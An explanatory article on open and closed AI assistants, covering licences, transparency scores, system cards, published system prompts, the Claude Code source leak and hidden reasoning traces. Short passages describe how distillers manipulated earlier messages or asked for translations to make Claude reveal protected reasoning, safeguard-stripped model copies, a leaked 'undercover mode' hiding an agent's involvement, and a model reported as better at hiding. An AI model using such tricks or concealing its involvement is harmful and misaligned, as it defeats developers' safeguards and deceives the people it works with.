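# Open and Closed AI Assistants: Transparency, Auditing and Misuse

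## What are open and closed AI assistants?

An AI assistant is a software product that answers questions, writes text or code, and carries out tasks for its user. ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi are well-known examples. Each runs on a language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces a reply piece by piece. How a model responds to a given input depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that its developer sets through training. A computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts a vast body of text well, then adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions. The largest models now have a trillion weights or more.

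People usually classify AI assistants by who can obtain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. This distinction is useful, but it covers only one part of the product. Someone who asks a question on a website that runs an open-weight model may know no more about what happens to that question than a ChatGPT user does.

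### The layers of an assistant

A model's weights are files. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Anyone who has the files can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. This can make it write in a firm's house style or stop it from habitually refusing requests. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but the customer never receives the resulting weights.

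To run a downloaded model, a user needs a server that loads the model's files into the memory of graphics processors and passes requests through them. Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi K3 gives one-line commands that start such a server on the reader's own hardware. The server then accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. The hardware for a large model is expensive. Amazon's Ergo model, released on 1 December 2026, takes up 626 gigabytes in its smallest official version and needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Users have to rent or buy a server for models of this size, but much smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop.

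Before the user's first message, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever deploys it. The prompt may set the tone, list forbidden topics or describe the available tools. Deployers can use the same weights for a maths tutor or a customer complaints assistant by changing the prompt.

The tools come from the harness, the software around the model. In a coding agent, the harness reads the model's output, runs the command it contains, feeds the result back as new input, and repeats this until the task is finished. Harnesses affect results enough that developers name them when they report test scores. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, the model ran the Terminal-Bench 2.1 test in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code, and the SWE-Marathon test in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. For rival models on Terminal-Bench, Moonshot reported each model's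 best score in any harness.

Filters are separate checks, often small models themselves, that inspect a request or a reply and block it if it looks harmful. A download of the model doesn't include them because they run on the developer's servers, whereas it does include any refusals the developer trained into the weights. Logs are records of users' requests and the replies they received, which whoever runs the server can keep.

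Control over these layers varies with the arrangement:

| Layer | Closed product | Open-weight model at a hosting provider | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer holds them | Developer publishes them; provider runs a copy and may alter it | User runs a copy and may alter it |
| Server | Developer or its cloud partner | Provider | User |
| System prompt | Developer; API customers add their own | Provider, or the business that builds on its service | User |
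| Harness | Developer; API customers may bring their own | Provider, or the business that builds on its service | User |
| Filters | Developer | Provider, if it runs any | User, if there are any |
| Logs | Developer | Provider | User |

Newcomers tend to overlook the hosting provider, in the middle column, which is a company that runs a model, often someone else's, and sells access to it. Hosting providers matter because a developer may not have enough computers to meet demand. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Once Moonshot released the weights, other firms could help meet the demand. On 27 July, Willison counted seven providers already selling the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price.

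A customer who uses a model through a hosting provider sends requests to the provider's servers instead of the developer's. According to Amazon, its cloud service Bedrock, which hosts Ergo, does not store customers' data or train on it. But KIberblick reports that customers in Frankfurt or Zurich can only reach Ergo on Bedrock through global routing, so their requests may go to data centres anywhere in the world. Ergo's weights are public, but this makes no difference to these customers unless they are willing to run the model themselves.

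### Open and closed parts in one product

Because the layers are separate pieces of software, an assistant can combine open and closed ones. For example, OpenAI published the source code of its Codex command-line tool, a coding harness, in 2025, but the GPT models that Codex normally runs remain closed. A programmer can read how Codex assembles its instructions and executes commands but cannot examine the model.

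The reverse combination, an open-weight model in a proprietary product, is just as common. Kiro is Amazon's proprietary coding environment, and Ergo is one of the models it can run. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Amazon offers Ergo through Bedrock, inside Kiro, and as a download for the customer's own hardware. The weights are the same in each case, but someone who downloads them gets none of Kiro's code.

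An assistant can also combine layers from rival companies. The Chinese company Z.ai tested its open-weight model GLM-5.3 entirely inside Claude Code, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT firm noze. Whether an assistant is open therefore depends on which layer is meant.

### Degrees of release

Even for the model alone, "open" covers a range. At one end, the developer offers the model only as a service. An open-weight release adds the weights, but the developer can withhold nearly everything else. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5, an earlier model in the same line, under a very permissive licence, yet *GLM-5 Scales Up* lists its specific architecture, training data and training method as undisclosed. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, so outsiders can study how the developer made it and, with enough computing power, reproduce it.

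The term "open source" is older than any of this and has a more exact meaning. For ordinary software, it implies that anyone may obtain the source code and may use, change and pass on the program. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, extended the idea to AI in 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition starts from four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. It then lists what a person must have in order to exercise them:

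- **Data information:** a description of all the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It covers where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and it says where to get whatever is publicly available or for sale.
- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data, training the model and running it.
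- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings.

The weights, code and data information must all come under terms that preserve the freedoms. Under the definition, a developer that publishes only the weights cannot call them "open source weights", because that label also requires the data information and code used to produce them.

The definition does not, however, require developers to release the training data itself. All Things Open, a publication on open-source software, says this is because European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but not redistribute them, and because a duty to publish everything would rule out open-source models trained on private material such as medical records. A model can therefore meet the definition without being "fully open" in the sense above, since some of its data may be unavailable.

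Most models that people call open source fail the definition because they lack the required materials or because their licences restrict use. A training presentation by OSPO Alliance (2025) lists Llama, Mixtral and Granite as models that do not comply. Mixtral had a standard open-source licence, so it failed because of missing materials, and GLM-5 is a similar case. Other models have licences that reserve some uses for those with the developer's permission, which takes away the freedom to use the system for any purpose. Many of the largest recent models have both problems.

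The term "open source" is still used loosely. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) applies it to Kimi K3 in its title, although Willison points out that Moonshot itself consistently writes "open weight". Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as "Pure Open: an MIT open-source license" in the model card, which SemiAnalysis quotes. This describes the licence accurately, but releasing weights under an open-source licence does not make the model open source.

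### Permissive and restricted licences

The MIT licence, which dates from the 1980s, is a few short paragraphs long. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice with it, and it disclaims all liability. Apache 2.0 is similarly permissive, but it is longer and also covers patents. A company can build a product on a model released under either licence without telling the developer.

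Restricted licences often start from the MIT text and add conditions. Moonshot AI's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, repeats the MIT grant nearly word for word. It adds only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence keeps that duty and adds a condition for hosting providers. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if its group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. The clause exempts products in which the model works only inside particular features or a harness, so a firm may put Kimi K3 inside its own closed assistant without that agreement, as long as it does not also run a large hosting business.

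Z.ai's change was milder. GLM-5.2 carried the plain MIT licence, while GLM-5.3 has a custom licence that requires hosting businesses with revenue above 10 billion dollars to pass a security review, whose scope Z.ai determines. noze judges that this discretion puts the licence outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, though it works just like MIT for any company of normal size. Brand and Lambert (2026) are more concerned in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, noting that the revenue of "affiliates" counts towards the threshold but the licence never defines the word.

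Of these licences, Ergo's goes furthest in regulating what users do. Its hosting clause has a 20-million-dollar threshold, based on the whole group's revenue, not on earnings from Ergo. There is also an acceptable-use policy that bans, among other things, deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. The day after the release, KIberblick found versions without the safeguards on Hugging Face, where most developers publish weights. Anyone using them breaches the licence, but Amazon cannot recall the files.

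Commercial interest is a likelier explanation than region for why some developers have adopted more restrictive licences. A developer that sells access to its own large model has reason to stop other hosts from undercutting it, but less reason to restrict a small one. Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, is still under plain MIT. In September 2026, Brand and Lambert saw a split by region, with Google and Meta having moved to Apache 2.0 while the leading Chinese developers grew more restrictive, but releases since then fit that pattern poorly. Mistral, a French company, had used Apache 2.0 for the predecessor of its Large 4 model (Le Recul, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026), but it released Large 4 under an adapted MIT licence that is free until the user sells model hosting (KIberblick, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). Amazon then did something similar.

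### The main models in December 2026

The best-known closed models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. In its announcement of Ergo, Amazon (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as closed models for comparison. At least one of these three beats every open-weight model on most of the tests Amazon reports. A company can release both open and closed models. Google keeps Gemini closed, but Brand and Lambert list it among the developers that release open models under Apache 2.0.

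The main open-weight models are too large for most organisations to run comfortably. Moonshot AI's current flagship has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. In early November, TechNode reported the release of its weights (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Mistral describes Large 4 as a one-trillion-parameter model that customers can host themselves.

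| Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | November 2026 | Custom ("kimi-k3.1-pro") |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1.1 trillion | December 2026 | Custom, with hosting clause and acceptable-use policy |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1 trillion | October 2026 | Adapted MIT, with hosting clause |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion | August 2026 | Adapted MIT, with security review for the largest hosts |
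| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai, China | 321 billion | August 2026 | MIT |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, US | up to 32 billion | November 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

Olmo is the only fully open model in the table. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, released Olmo 3 with its training data, code and snapshots of the weights from successive stages of training. OSPO Alliance had already cited the earlier OLMo as an example of open-source AI, along with Pythia, a set of models built for research. Olmo 3 is a small fraction of the size of the other models and much less suited to hard programming jobs than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But researchers can check whether a particular document was in its training data, which they can't do for the other five.

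## What counts as transparency, and how much do developers disclose?

People use "transparency" to describe publishing a model's training data, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3, but also publishing a long safety report on a closed model or releasing weights with hardly any explanation. Three narrower terms help separate these practices. Disclosure is what a developer tells the public about a model and its development. Inspectability is how far outsiders can examine the model and its software directly. Auditability is how far outsiders can test a specific claim about the model and reach a justified verdict.

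The US company Writer discloses details about training Palmyra X5, a closed model it sells to businesses, but gives outsiders few ways to check its claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Writer has published how much computing power, energy and water the training took, and that the company puts the cost at 7 to 8 million dollars. Writer has not released the code and prompts that would let others repeat its tests, and nobody can confirm the training cost by querying the model.

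Researchers can inspect the weights of Meta's Llama 4, but Meta published no technical report for the model, as *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out. A researcher could study the weights for months and still not know where the training text came from.

Amazon's closed model Nova Premier comes closest to being auditable without being transparent. Wan and colleagues give Amazon no credit for disclosing the model's size and design because it reveals too little about them. However, Amazon names the outside parties it hired to evaluate the model's risks and says roughly how many outsiders have special access. Those people can test a claim and reach a verdict, but everyone else has to take the verdict on trust.

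Some claims are also easier to audit than others. It is fairly easy to test through an API whether a model refuses to write malware, but hard to test whether its developer trained it on pirated books, even with access to the weights.

### Who needs to know what

Chatbot users mostly need to know who keeps their conversations, whether the company will train on them, and what the assistant will refuse to do. Privacy policies cover this only in part. Wan and colleagues found that the policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, do not specify whether a deletion request also removes the user's data from the training corpus.

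A company that builds an assistant into its own product takes on some of the model's risks. It needs to know which version it is using, how much notice it will get before that version changes, and whether the training data could draw it into a copyright dispute. Six of the thirteen developers that Wan and colleagues examined publish no versioning protocol.

To repeat a test, auditors need the exact model version, the prompts, the scoring code and enough access to run them. A written promise from the developer not to sue over good-faith research also helps.

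The public, including people who never choose a model, needs totals and trends, such as how much electricity training consumes, what people use the models for, and how often something goes seriously wrong. Users can't work these out from a chat window, and neither can an auditor with access to one model.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual attempt to measure disclosure. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produced the third edition in December 2025. It consists of 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about what a company has made public, each worth one point. They fall into three domains:

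- **Upstream (34 indicators):** what went into the model, including data, human labour, computing power, energy and money.
- **Model (30):** the model's design, capabilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company released it.
- **Downstream (36):** what happens after release, including who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules and how it reports incidents.

The researchers asked 23 companies to write reports on their flagship models. Seven agreed. The others declined, some without giving a reason. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote the reports themselves for six companies that seemed too important to leave out, using public documents and an AI agent that searched for anything they had missed.

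Two members of the team then scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies saw their provisional scores and could object or publish more information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. The scoring was lenient in places. A company that lacked a piece of information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, could earn the point by saying so and naming whoever had it.

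| Developer | Model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
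| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

The mean score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. It is also the only company that describes its training data well enough for others to replicate it and gives outsiders such as auditors access to the data.

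### What developers keep to themselves

The thirteen companies disclose least about training data. They earned an average of 15% of the possible points on its size, composition and availability, and eight earned nothing. They averaged 25% on how much people use the models and for what, 26% on computing power, and 29% on the models' wider impact. Ten companies published nothing about the environmental cost of training. None revealed how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

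Companies have reasons to withhold information. Wan and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. Google argued that figures on computing power could help rivals or attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic said that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. But IBM earned every upstream point, so these pressures don't keep every company from disclosing this information.

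There has been little sign of improvement since. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no leading model whose developer had reported how much computation its training took. Outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and nearly all the leading models of the past year have no estimate. Developers know the figures, and Ritchie argues that they could publish them immediately. The figures would help to show whether AI is advancing mainly through more hardware, which factories and power grids limit, or through better methods, which could improve much faster.

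Developers of open models also leave gaps in what they disclose about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information on training data that the Open Source AI Definition requires. The workers behind the data get even less attention. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of how the makers of code-writing models document ethical sourcing, found that their model cards concentrate on topics such as licensing, accuracy and acknowledging sources. Most cards largely neglect six of the study's twenty aspects, and most of those six concern society or labour.

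### Do open developers disclose more?

Developers with open-weight flagship models disclose more on average than those with closed ones. The five open developers in the Index average 50 points, and the eight closed ones average 35. The open group leads in all three domains, and its lead is largest in the upstream domain.

However, this lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, were arguably the most prominent open developers of 2025, and they average just under 30, which is below the closed group's average. Stanford HAI therefore warns against assuming that a company that releases weights will be open about anything else.

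Removing the open group's two best performers while leaving Writer in the closed group is a little unfair. Without Writer, the closed group also averages just under 30. The top three companies all sell to businesses. So does Amazon, and these four average 68, while the other nine average 29. Among those nine, open and closed developers score about the same, averaging 30 and 28. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they inherit the model's risks. A developer's type of customer seems to predict its disclosure better than whether it releases weights, though thirteen companies are too few to prove it.

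Open and closed developers also differ in what they disclose. The next table gives the percentage of available points that six well-known companies earned on selected topics.

| Topic | DeepSeek (open) | Meta (open) | Alibaba (open) | Anthropic (closed) | Google (closed) | OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's size and design | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Properties of training data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
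| Computing power | 44 | 22 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Risks | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards in the model | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Monitoring after release | 0 | 29 | 0 | 57 | 43 | 71 |

The open developers did better on the technical topics, partly because downloadable files reveal much of a model's design anyway. The closed developers reported more about risks and their efforts to reduce them. Someone worried about misuse would have learned more from OpenAI's documents than from Alibaba's, even though Alibaba had released its model for download.

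### How far can the scores be trusted?

The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 is a poor measure of change. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same between 2024 and 2025, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the rest stricter. Four companies that joined in 2025 also pulled the average down, scoring between 14 and 32. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average, and much of that came from Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points after it switched to a closed flagship model.

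Still, some companies did become more secretive, regardless of which indicators are used. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta reported using 16,000 processors of a particular type for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave the type and the total hours without the number of processors.

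Another complaint is that the Index rewards companies for cooperating. Companies that wrote their own reports average 54, and those that left it to the researchers average 25. Some of that gap must be an artefact, because a company can put unpublished facts into its own report and the researchers can't. Wan and colleagues therefore looked at six indicators based on public evidence, such as open weights or a change log, that they would have found either way. Companies with their own reports earned 4.6 of those six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. So the uncooperative companies probably do disclose less, though by a smaller margin than the total scores suggest. Open developers still lead when the companies are split by who wrote the report, by 17 points among those that wrote their own and by 6 among the rest.

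A harder problem is that the Index gives a company its point for publishing a statement, whether or not anyone can check it. Twelve of the thirteen companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company did so for tests of its safeguards. Accurate results can also mislead if a developer leaves out some of the tests it ran or reports figures from a version other than the one it released. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which developers would disclose both, which most readers otherwise have no way of finding out. The best defence of the Index is that a precise public statement at least gives auditors something to test and journalists something to quote back later. The Index measures how much companies are willing to put on record, so a high score is no evidence that a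 model is safe.

The scores are also becoming outdated. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was still the latest edition on the index's website in early December 2026, but newer models have replaced nearly all those in the table. Mistral, which the table lists as closed, has since released the weights of Large 4. Wan and colleagues expect European rules on training data to raise scores in the next edition.

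### What system cards tell a reader

The best source on a current model is usually its system card, or model card, where the developer describes the model and its tests. These cards vary widely in length. The card for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares 28 cards. Moonshot AI's card for the open-weight Kimi K3 is a single web page with a link to a separate technical report.

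| Item | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and design | OpenAI publishes no parameter count | 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active at a time, with a layer-by-layer summary |
| Computation used in training | Not published | Not on the card |
| Harmful requests | OpenAI reports results against its previous model | No section |
| Alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends | A section with tests and their limits | No section |
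| Corrections | Dated change log | None on the page |
| Checking by outsiders | Through OpenAI's service only | Anyone with the hardware can run the weights |

Developers of closed models normally don't disclose parameter counts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, compares one of them with two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, and leaves the row for total parameters blank for all three closed models.

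On safety, the positions are reversed. OpenAI reports how GPT-6 Astra handles requests for help with fraud or violent attacks, including difficult cases from real use and from people it asked to attack the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the model is better at hiding than its predecessor and that its hacking ability meets the company's own "Critical" threshold. Companies have little reason to invent such unflattering results, which makes them more believable than the benchmark scores. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it, adding that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

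Most of the Kimi K3 card consists of scores on 45 benchmarks, with notes on the harness and settings for many of them, which are useful to a programmer who wants to repeat a test. The card has no information on what Kimi K3 refuses. In one note, Moonshot AI counts refusals on a set of security-related coding tasks, but only for its American rivals' models.

Even thorough system cards need careful reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so readers have to check which configuration a result describes. A card may also rely on an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model's risk is low partly because it is no more capable overall than Claude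 Fable 5, which the company had already assessed, so readers who want the evidence need the earlier card as well. First versions can also contain mistakes. Two days after releasing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected the model's name on several charts and the setting behind one of its best results.

### Published behaviour rules

System cards describe how a model behaved in tests. Some developers also publish rules for how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These rules cover, for example, whose instructions the model should follow when a user and a deployer disagree, and which requests it should refuse no matter who makes them. They differ from an acceptable-use policy, which tells customers what they may do with the model.

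When a developer publishes the rules for its model, users can tell whether a strange refusal was intended, and auditors can test the model against those rules. But the rules only describe what the developer intends, so readers need the system card or independent tests for evidence that the model follows them.

In the 2025 Index, developers did comparatively well on this topic, which also includes publishing the system prompt. They earned 67% of the points on average. Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs received full marks, and Mistral received none. However, a developer can disclose less about a newer model than about an earlier one. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of request the model should treat as harmful, such as help with terrorism or self-harm, but Wan and colleagues found no equivalent for Llama 4. With an open-weight model, such rules describe only the version the developer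 released, since fine-tuning can replace them.

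## What can a user see while the assistant works?

System cards and behaviour rules describe a model in general, so a programmer who wants to know why a coding agent deleted a file needs a record of that job. The record's completeness depends on the harness as well as the model.

### One coding request, two assistants

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a login test fails and fix the problem. She could use Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's closed harness. Or she could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on her company's server and use it in OpenCode, a harness with published source code.

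The model repeatedly calls tools and reads the results, for instance by running a test and reading its output. While working towards an answer, it also writes text called a reasoning trace.

| What she may want to log | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenCode with Kimi K3.1 Pro on her company's server |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Unpublished, but she can capture what the harness sends | Full text, which she can edit |
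| Tool calls | Commands, file edits and their results | Commands, file edits and their results |
| Reasoning trace | A summary or nothing | Full text |
| Filter decisions | A notice when a filter blocks or reroutes a request | No filters unless the company adds them |
| Model version | The model's name in the response | The exact weight files |

Both harnesses run commands on her machine, so she can reconstruct what either agent did. With Claude Code, it is harder to find out why. She can read its system prompt by recording the traffic that leaves her machine, but she can't see anything Anthropic adds on its servers. It can also be hard to tell why a filter blocked something. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a passage she never typed can trigger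 a block.

Her company might instead rent Kimi from a hosting provider. The marketplace OpenRouter passes on reasoning text unless the customer asks it not to, so she would normally still get the trace. But she would have to trust what the provider says about its filters and which version of Kimi it runs.

### Who publishes system prompts?

Anthropic and xAI both publish system prompts for their chat products, though neither has published everything. Anthropic began in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). For current models, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses when web search is on. The published prompts don't apply to the API.

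The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) that Anthropic had also left out descriptions of some of the model's tools. These descriptions cover what each tool does and when the model should use it, so without them a reader can't fully explain why the assistant searched the web for one question and not for another. The institute found that OpenAI and Google published no system prompts for their most advanced systems. Anyone hosting Meta's or DeepSeek's open-weight models could write their own prompt, but neither company disclosed the one in its own chat service.

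xAI started publishing after an embarrassing incident. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that, by xAI's account, the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for a separate incident that February. The repository covers the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X.

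In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said and adopted his view. xAI changed the prompt to tell the model to rely on its own analysis. Because the prompt was public, Willison could point to the exact line xAI had added.

That same month, Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI blamed a prompt that told the model not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", but Willison found no such line in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating them by hand, and he suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically. Even then, readers would have to take xAI's word that the published prompt was the one in use.

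### Open and closed harnesses

A coding agent's source code determines which files the agent sends to the model, when it asks permission before running a command, and what it drops when a conversation grows too long. OpenAI has published the source of Codex, so users can look these things up and change them. Google also published the source of its own agent, Gemini CLI, in 2025. Users of closed agents such as Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro have to rely on documentation and experiments.

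Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code's source public as well. Companies usually scramble the code of a closed program before releasing it. But version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which Anthropic uploaded to the public package registry npm, included a source map, a debugging file that translates the scrambled code back into the original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March 2026 and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

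The map exposed more than 512,000 lines of code. By the time Anthropic withdrew the package, programmers had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic blamed human error and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, TechSpot reports. A similar exposure had happened in 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*.

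Readers of the code found signs of two possible future features. Kairos would let the agent keep working in the background, and autoDream would tidy up its memory between sessions. Readers also found an "undercover mode", which TBPN Digest's *Claude Code source code leaked to NPM via accidentally published map file* (2026) describes as a way to hide Claude Code's involvement in projects. This matters most to people who don't use Claude Code but maintain projects that receive its contributions. However, the leaked code contained none of Claude's weights, and it shows only one version of a program that Anthropic updates often.

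### Why closed developers hide reasoning traces

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning through the API, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting now returns the raw reasoning. The newest models leave the reasoning field empty by default, and customers who opt in get a summary written by a different model.

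OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar policy. Customers can request a summary of the hidden reasoning and see its length in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Both companies charge for reasoning tokens that customers can't read.

Anthropic's main stated reason is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but rivals can also use it to copy a model. Traces are especially useful for this because they contain the intermediate steps. The Chinese financial journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic compared training on full traces with training on summaries, using outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified,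 a test of fixing real software bugs, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries therefore make copying less effective, but the model trained on them still fixed most of the bugs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

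One of these measures protects reasoning traces in long conversations. The API returns each trace in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Distillers had learned to edit the part of the conversation before the trace to make Claude decrypt and print it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have been changed. This check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other models.

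Anthropic has also reportedly banned tens of thousands of accounts, and its filters catch tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic describes the evidence for the 90 to 99% reduction as early. The figure also can't include harvesting that Anthropic fails to detect, so it would miss a distiller with a new method.

Anthropic argues that all this is for safety, because companies that copy a model's abilities don't necessarily copy its safeguards, so a distilled model could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. For example, it says Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, distilled the hacking abilities of leading US models. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from catching up cheaply. It says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, although protecting its lead is presumably worth more.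 OpenAI has given both kinds of reason. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the company shows only summaries "for safety", and when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the traces.

Raw traces can also be misused, because they can contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer, or a deployer's confidential instructions. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company still lets people read the raw traces of gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, but doesn't offer them for its hosted models. It would have little choice with gpt-oss, since anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can read everything the model writes.

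A hidden trace makes it harder for the programmer with the failing login test to diagnose a bad fix. She can't see whether the model misread her request, overlooked a file or dropped a better approach. If she asks Claude to write out its reasoning in the reply, a filter may block the request. The measures against distillation may also force honest customers to rewrite software that edits earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation.

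### Is a full trace worth having?

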